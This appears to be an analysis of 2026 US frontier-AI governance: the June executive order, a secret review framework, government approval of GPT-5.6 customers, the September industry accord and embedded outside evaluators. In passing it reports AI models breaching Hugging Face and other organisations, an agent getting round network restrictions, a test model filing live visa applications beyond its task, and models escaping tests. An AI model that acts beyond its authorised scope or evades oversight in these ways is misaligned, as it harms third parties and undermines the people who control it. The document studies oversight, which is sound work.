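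The 30-day limit applies only to the first stage of a launch, the government's review. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then goes to "trusted partners", chosen in collaboration with officials, before it is released to the public. A developer would comply with these terms if it allowed one day of testing, or if it allowed a month of testing and then kept the model with partners for another month.

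The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and its disclaimer rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licences, preclearance or permits. Levi and colleagues still think a developer that declines may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources early or become a trusted partner for other companies' models.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

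Trump gave the agencies until 1 August to work out the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed the industry. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, though one source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

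The public knows the framework's contents only through people who attended. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This avoids testing a version that the developer will soon change, but the review then happens when a delay would harm the developer most and little time remains to fix a serious fault.

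During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees get only limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review burdens developers more than a simple wait would, because they use unreleased models in their own work. The limit would also partly address Helen Toner's concern that staff could misuse a model before release. The June order had already called for protection against insider risk, so the August terms may only spell out what developers had been told to expect.

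Two developers are known to have given the government early access to models since the order. Google said on 21 July, before the framework was ready, that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish test results or reveal who took part.

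The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the framework documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### GPT-5.6 and the customers the government approved

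The same office helped arrange the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The idea came out of OpenAI's talks with that office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information. After OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

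Lutnick had signed the Fable letter earlier that month, so OpenAI had good reason to take him seriously. His call also meant that an understanding with two offices did not bind a third. Manzini's point about the most reluctant firm in an industry may therefore apply to agencies too. A developer that needs every agency's approval has to satisfy the most cautious one, and may not know in advance which agency that is.

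OpenAI agreed to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the government approved them "customer by customer", as Altman put it in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI had told the government "this is not our preferred long term model" and would work towards something more sustainable. A source told Gold that the company accepted the limits as a path to a public launch. Altman hoped for a broader release within a couple of weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

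OpenAI therefore got roughly the date it had hoped for. Officials gained time and a say over who used the model first. The approvals ended for GPT-5.6, but the practice Altman had objected to continued in another form. By mid-July officials were choosing which organisations got early access to frontier models. OpenAI may find this easier to accept than case-by-case approval if the procedure is predictable. Outsiders can't judge whether it is predictable, because the list of partners and the way officials choose them are secret.

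### What the six companies promised in September

In the summer before the accord of 29 September, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic confirmed three similar breaches by its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft did not, although it had made a testing agreement with CAISI and attended the August briefing.

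The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main terms. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

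The auditors' reports go to the board committee. None of these commitments gives a government tester access to a model or lets an official delay a launch, so the accord does not change who has authority over deployment.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though its signatories accept that it may later make sense to write its steps into law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves.

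On 3 December members of the administration's task force met the six companies and set dates for some of these measures. It took 65 days to agree on the dates. CNA reports that by 31 December, the deadline for hiring an auditor, each company is also to form its internal team and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the standards they are to check are due. The wording on the boards is softer, since the companies only "will aim to" have their committees meet on time.

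Auditors may also find it hard to be strict with the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be asked back. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel advising California's governor suggested considering having state officials assign auditors to companies. The September accord lets the company choose its auditor.

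Independent evaluators would still face the technical problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as systems become more complex, and are least accurate when several AI agents act together. An auditor could honestly confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed and still miss the next breach.

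### Jay Clayton's task force and the agencies around it

Five days after the signing, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. Clayton wants the government to be the "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and he has stressed that officials must ensure companies act on the accord.

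His task force can coordinate other agencies, but Congress has given it no power over releases. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, made this criticism in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The vice chairs have powers through their other posts. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers. That power might in principle cover a developer that falsely claimed to have kept the accord. Another, Emil Michael, defended the Pentagon's label against Anthropic.

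Michael is also responsible for designing how developers report incidents to the government. The need for this became clear in October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) states that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and that the department processed none of the applications.

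The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Under its reported charter, the Force is to examine whether such reporting should become a legal duty, so it made this demand before any decision to make it binding.

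Officials may also be taking a softer approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the Force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that is accurate, officials are offering leniency in return for information, much as Figueroa and colleagues' analysis of innovation and harm would recommend.

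CAISI seems to have become less central. In May it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and had completed more than 40 assessments, but it had no permanent basis in law. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had lost the job of director after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, and Chris Fall replaced him. The June order then let the National Security Agency's director decide, using classified tests, which models qualify for review, and the August framework split the review among several officials. Trahan objected that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The changes also make it harder for a developer to predict the next review from the last, because different people may run it.

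### The terms side by side

| | Executive order of 2 June | GPT-5.6 launch | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Federal agencies and any developer that joins | OpenAI, two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary | Trump and six companies |
| Threat behind it | A 90-day review, reportedly mandatory, which the White House withdrew | An export letter like Anthropic's | Possible legislation after the summer's breaches |
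| Main terms | Up to 30 days of government access, then release to trusted partners | Government approval of each early customer | Internal controls, an internal team, outside auditors, board committees |
| Government hold on release | Delay, if the developer agrees | Strong for 13 days | None |
| Enforcement | No penalty, possible loss of contracts and early access | No formal penalty, but Commerce could have sent a letter | No legal penalty, follow-up by Clayton's task force |
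| What followed | An unpublished framework in August, early access to at least two models | Public launch on 9 July | First deadlines, for December and January |

### Whether stronger threats brought stronger terms

Developers conceded more when the government could more credibly threaten to compel them, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts. Lutnick could have sent OpenAI an export letter within hours, and OpenAI let officials approve its early customers one at a time. A compulsory 90-day review already looked less likely when Trump signed the June order, and developers got a voluntary review with a 30-day limit. By September legislation was even less likely, and the accord gives officials no control over a launch. The Fable case also fits, since Anthropic had to accept a new filter and continuing duties to get its model back online, while the known consequence for OpenAI was a delay.

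But the models were not equally dangerous. Officials considered GPT-5.6 on par with Mythos, which could explain the strict terms just as well as Lutnick's call could. The accord covers a company's models in general, so its terms were likely to be looser anyway than conditions on one worrying launch. Three settlements are too few to separate the effect of the threat's strength from the effect of the model's danger.

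The September terms don't fit the theory well. The summer's breaches should have made a law more likely, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act was already public in early August, yet the terms were weaker than those OpenAI had accepted in June. Perhaps developers cared mainly about what the executive branch might do. NPR described the accord as a signal that no regulation was coming for now, so the companies may have felt little pressure to offer more. This explanation is plausible, but anyone who uses it has to specify in advance whether the threat that matters is legislation or executive action.

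OpenAI may not have feared a federal law, since it published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision. A company that wants a law has little reason to make concessions to avoid one. Altman's memo suggests he was more worried that officials would keep approving customers case by case indefinitely. If so, OpenAI accepted a short delay to escape an improvised system, and would have welcomed some rules that other developers might have made concessions to prevent.

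### Whether the terms outlasted the threat

Developers continued to cooperate with the government after the Fable dispute ended. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for nine days after Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, and both Google and OpenAI were still giving the government early access to new models later in the summer.

The threat remained, though, since Commerce could still reimpose the controls. Developers that feared another letter would be expected to keep cooperating, but so would developers that wanted contracts or found the testing useful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, makes a more hopeful case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), arguing that self-regulation can be effective if the government and other stakeholders take part.

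The accord's signatories claim that their promises do not depend on a threat. They committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies". That claim had hardly been tested by early December, because the companies had not yet reached a deadline.

### Who bore the cost without taking part

Most of OpenAI's customers had no part in the talks over GPT-5.6 and waited 13 days for a model that approved organisations could already use. The delay probably mattered little to many of them. But a security firm whose competitor had been approved could have lost business, and it had no way to apply for approval. Other organisations outside the talks stood to gain, because the June order lets agencies help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use powerful models early, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them.

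Smaller developers have a more lasting problem. On the day of the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join a review whose terms they had not read. Joining also takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. To use invented numbers, if secure storage, access logs and staff with security clearances cost $5 million, that is 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million. Axios' sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework. That would spare them the expense but leave them without an official review to show customers.

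Excluding open models has mixed effects. Their developers avoid a month's delay, which could help them catch up with the leading companies, but Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models because these seem to have government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published. Publication would do the large developers very little harm, unless they benefit partly from their competitors being unable to read it.

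The accord could create a similar advantage later. The six signatories are to agree on safety standards among themselves, and the text allows for the steps to become law. If Congress enacts them, smaller companies will have to follow standards written around the budgets and methods of much larger ones. The safety benefits might justify that, but smaller developers have had no say in the trade-off.

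### What a record of compliance would need to contain

To assess pre-release review, outsiders would need to know when each developer submitted its model, how long officials tested it, what changes they requested, who used the model during the partner stage and when it was released to the public. They would also need to know what happened to developers that declined review. If one of those developers launched a comparable model and kept its contracts and customers, the process would be voluntary in practice, but if Commerce sent that developer a letter, the disclaimer in the June order would have very little practical effect.

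A list of hired auditors would prove only that the companies had met the accord's easiest deadline. The auditors' contracts matter more, especially who can dismiss the auditor, how much access it gets and whether it may publish its findings. The best evidence would come from an audit that found a serious fault shortly before a planned launch. If the board then held the model back until the company had fixed it, the commitments would have changed a decision. A year of clean reports would be harder to interpret, because either good controls or timid auditors could produce them.

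To show whether the threat was responsible, researchers would also have to compare the record before and after the threat changed for reasons unrelated to the developers' behaviour, such as a court ruling against export letters for hosted models. Officials could make this comparison possible without exposing sensitive results by publishing the dates and the requested changes some months after each launch.

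## Do public commitments hold when they become costly?

The September accord was still too new to test in early December, but developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and some have become expensive to keep. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on military use of Claude and lost its Pentagon business as a result. That same week, it dropped an older promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

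### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the eight commitments under three duties: making products safe before release, securing the models, and earning public trust. The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a company behind the leaders could release a model that the commitments didn't cover.

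The study used a detailed rubric for the eight commitments to score companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company earned about half the available marks, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores no better than one that does nothing, so a low mark doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Nor does a high mark show that the promise caused the behaviour. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and would be "insane" not to. Promising to test therefore requires almost no change in what they do.

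Sixteen developers made stronger commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, which gave it considerable discretion. In a statement on the Paris summit the following February, Anthropic welcomed the companies' plans but said that governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

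### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. Under the policy, if a model turned out to be too risky, Anthropic would not release it until the safeguards were good enough.

The first version also promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this, but pointed out that the original promise had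 also covered detailed "warning sign" tests, which the current policy lacked. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people would have seen it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing, but it would now no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It replaced the old pledge with published risk reports and with roadmaps for its safety work. Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses", and Semafor reported at the time that the company had eased the policy to avoid slowing its development.

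There is a reasonable case for the revision. If a careful developer stops while an equally capable rival continues, customers move to the rival and the danger to the public may barely change. It is also better for a company to say beforehand that it expects to break a promise under those conditions.

But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is close, which is when it has the most to gain from breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to lose 42 by breaking a promise to pause. It pauses when continuing would gain it 30, and continues when a close rival raises that gain to 60. If it rewrites the promise to lapse whenever a rival is close, it behaves exactly as before, but its record of kept promises improves because continuing in the second case no longer counts as breaking one.

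### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some work later in the year. OpenAI described its August holds in the post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| When | What the developer held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability |
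| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training meant for deployment, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack in July |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Breaches of three organisations by its own models |
| Late September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got round network restrictions on 20 September |
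| October | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | Amodei's call to slow down, with no incident by the company's account |

The cause of the September pause is uncertain. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got around the restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra reached most readers through Reuters.

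Only the first row comes close to showing a developer acting on a prior promise, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already called for safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. But the Hugging Face attack had happened a few weeks earlier and might have prompted the same caution without the framework. Most of the other holds followed an incident. The shelved release followed a bad test result, so it supports the view that disputes depend on evidence at least as well as the view that promises bind developers.

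These holds were also fairly short. Mowshowitz noted on 19 November that OpenAI had a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market. Shelving its predecessor probably cost the company weeks of sales, and releasing it could easily have cost more if that had led to another public breach.

### The calls to slow down

Staff asked for a slower pace before their employers did. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Reece (2026) quotes their statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the letter's claim that AI is rapidly taking over AI research. They were less sure that this would create severe risks, or that slowing down would do more good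 than harm. If a slowdown became necessary, they wanted thresholds fixed in advance, and incentives for companies that crossed one to move resources away from the riskiest research.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned models might do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time.

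Anthropic's CEO proposed a plan with three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) remarked that the company would act alone only in letting itself be watched, while slowing down depended on others. Rivals who agree to limit their output risk breaking competition law, so the second step needs the government's help.

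Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Some members of Congress were not satisfied. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties. Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off.

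Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing. It outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a general rule tying progress in abilities to progress in safety. Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had broken that promise, because the condition depends on what its leaders believe.

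Alongside the essay, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next advanced model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. In Fearon's terms, the delay is a sunk-cost signal rather than a hand-tying one, because Anthropic gives up at least six weeks whatever it does next. That makes it better evidence of sincerity than another promise would be. However, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much Anthropic gave up, because only the company knows how firm the November date was.

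Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, while Anthropic itself planned to try a wait of 14 days. This difference is what one would expect if competition affects how long a company is willing to wait, since a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, whereas a law would make them wait too.

In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. He said the bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay opposes broad limits on state law and asks for the government to have wider power to block models. If Bullock is right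 about the draft, the company's lobbying in October contradicted the position its chief executive took in November.

### What evaluators were promised and what they got

The evaluator pledge is the best test of a public promise in 2026, because Amodei described it in some detail. According to Infobae, evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to staff and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

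Six days later the company named its first partner, Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two firms said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was paying the firm that would evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

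Keeping the promise then began to look risky. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, found that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

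One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A week later, the company announced that six people from METR had started working there. The softening came before Reuters published its story, so public embarrassment can't have been the direct cause, though Anthropic may already have known that journalists were asking questions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. It signed separate agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

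| | Amodei's September pledge | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of the company's own risk teams | Roughly that, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, with different terms for each group |
| Publication | No editorial control, redaction of sensitive information only | No company veto, and narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | Redaction of confidential information, with further limits for some groups |
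| Checking whether the company follows its own safety rules | Included | Included | Not part of any of the four assessments |

Anthropic came much closer to what it had promised, at least with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company is creating three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company uses evaluators because some of the evidence about risk is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. Evaluators have to negotiate so hard for access to that evidence for the same reason.

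OpenAI's assessors have useful but narrow jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that this was less than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

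Apollo has six people and four months for its pilot evaluation at OpenAI. They must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read its internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In return, Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. This is useful because readers of a favourable report will know how much it leaves out.

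OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord calls only for outside assessment, so OpenAI could claim to have kept that promise while falling short of a stronger one.

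The difference between the two companies fits the prediction that specific promises hold better than general ones. Amodei had listed desks, badges and publication rights, while Altman's pledge was a brief reply to someone else's essay. But Anthropic had also come up with the idea and had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, so its promise was probably easier to keep.

### The government's promise not to license

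Governments also make public commitments. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but within the month the Commerce Department had required a licence for two models and officials were approving GPT-5.6's early customers.

A developer that relied on the general message would have been misled. But the disclaimer's narrow wording protected the administration from a clear charge of breaking its word, much as vague threats protect the leaders Snyder and Borghard studied.

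The administration did badly in the November midterm elections, but voters do not seem to have been punishing it for breaking its assurance about licensing. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash. Wiblin also cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Most voters therefore disliked President Trump's opposition to binding rules, and the surprise controls of June moved policy in the direction they favoured.

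### Who punished a retreat

| Commitment | Outcome by early December | What the developer or government suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers: test models before release | Kept, at little cost | Nothing |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Kept at a high cost | The Pentagon's supply chain label |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Revised | Critical press |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Revised | Critical press |
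| Anthropic: embed outside evaluators | Largely kept with METR, at some risk to trade secrets | Critics who wanted an actual slowdown |
| OpenAI: embed outside evaluators | Partly met | Public criticism from researchers and former staff |
| White House: no licensing requirement | Contradicted in practice | A lawsuit and a critical hearing |

The Pentagon imposed the heaviest penalty in the table on Anthropic for keeping its word and refusing to drop its two restrictions. Anthropic's retreat from the pause pledge did it little harm that outsiders can see. Investors put $81.3 billion into the company nine months after that retreat. Some of them may have preferred the new policy because it makes an expensive stoppage less likely, and customers had little reason to object to getting new models sooner.

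Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw outside evaluators haggling with the company over small improvements in access. By his account, he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already publicly promised the access, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers that autumn, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. One of the other two, Tomek Korbak, has called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

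That supports the guess that employees remember promises without being reminded. It also shows that their power is limited, because a company can dismiss the people most likely to notice a breach. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, they may make other staff more careful about talking to evaluators, as Mowshowitz warns.

Recruits may have more influence than current staff. Amodei writes in the November essay that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Recruitment would therefore give developers an incentive to make promises as well as keep them. However, Amodei is chief executive of the company that benefits, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have an incentive to cite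 such a practice as their reason.

Public officials mostly reacted to the incidents. California sued OpenAI in the week of the evaluator announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that GPT-6 Astra be taken out of public use, citing models that had escaped their tests. The companies would have faced much of this pressure even if they had never promised anything.

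So the audience-cost account explains the year's largest retreat poorly and the evaluator pledge somewhat better. Amodei doesn't rely on it. According to InfoCom, he thinks a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, which is why he wants a law.

### Telling a binding promise from a convenient one

A promise binds if the developer would have acted differently without it. The best evidence would be documents written before a decision, showing that a model was ready, that launching it would have been profitable, and that managers held it back because of the promise. Companies rarely publish such records, but California's lawsuit could bring some of OpenAI's records into court.

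Two of the 2026 commitments will face informative tests early in 2027. Anthropic postponed pretraining to finish security and alignment work. If that work is late and a rival has just launched a stronger model, the company will have to choose between delaying pretraining further and starting on schedule with the work unfinished. METR has access to the company's systems and should be able to tell whether the work was finished, if Anthropic defined "finished" in writing beforehand.

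OpenAI intends to let Transluce conduct a second assessment of about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. If the other assessors also get wider access and more freedom to talk to staff, the November terms were a first phase, as the company says. Korbak's reading is the better one if the terms stay the same after public attention fades.

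## What changes when several governments share the authority?

The disputes examined so far mostly involved one developer and one government, but OpenAI has faced several governments at once. Federal officials were testing the company's models, but California brought the lawsuit that may put its records before a court. By late 2026 OpenAI was also answering questions from the European Commission, and British Columbia was suing it over a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Each of these governments has some power over what OpenAI does within that government's territory, but none can make another government allow a model.

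### What an extra veto player changes

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis asked why some political systems change their policies easily and others hardly at all. A new policy can replace the status quo only if every veto player, meaning anyone whose agreement is required, prefers it. Adding another veto player can remove options but can't add any. Policies therefore tend to last longer when there are more veto players and when they want very different things.

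Adding a veto player doesn't always make a release more restricted, though. Suppose three governments must all consent to a single worldwide version, and they accept at most 70, 60 and 40 on the earlier scale from 0 (no access) to 100 (unrestricted access). The developer can't go above 40. Adding a fourth government that accepts up to 50 makes no difference, because it would accept any version that the strictest government accepts. Tsebelis calls this absorption. But if the fourth government accepts at most 10, the worldwide limit falls to 10.

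Tsebelis also expected agencies and courts to have more freedom where there are many veto players, because legislators can't easily agree on a law to overrule them. That fits the United States in 2026 fairly well. Congress passed no licensing law, while Commerce officials reinterpreted export rules and state attorneys general turned to consumer protection law.

Most governments don't have to consent before a launch, so they aren't strictly veto players, but they can still punish a developer afterwards. When several authorities or employers try to influence the same agent, economists call it common agency, after a 1986 article by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston. Suppose a developer has 100 staff-weeks for compliance, and one authority fines it for weak security tests while another fines it for poor copyright records. If one authority raises its fine, the developer moves staff to that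 work, and the other has to raise its own fine to get them back. Both fines go up, but the developer still does 100 staff-weeks of work. When the same test would satisfy both authorities, each may instead wait for the other to pay for it.

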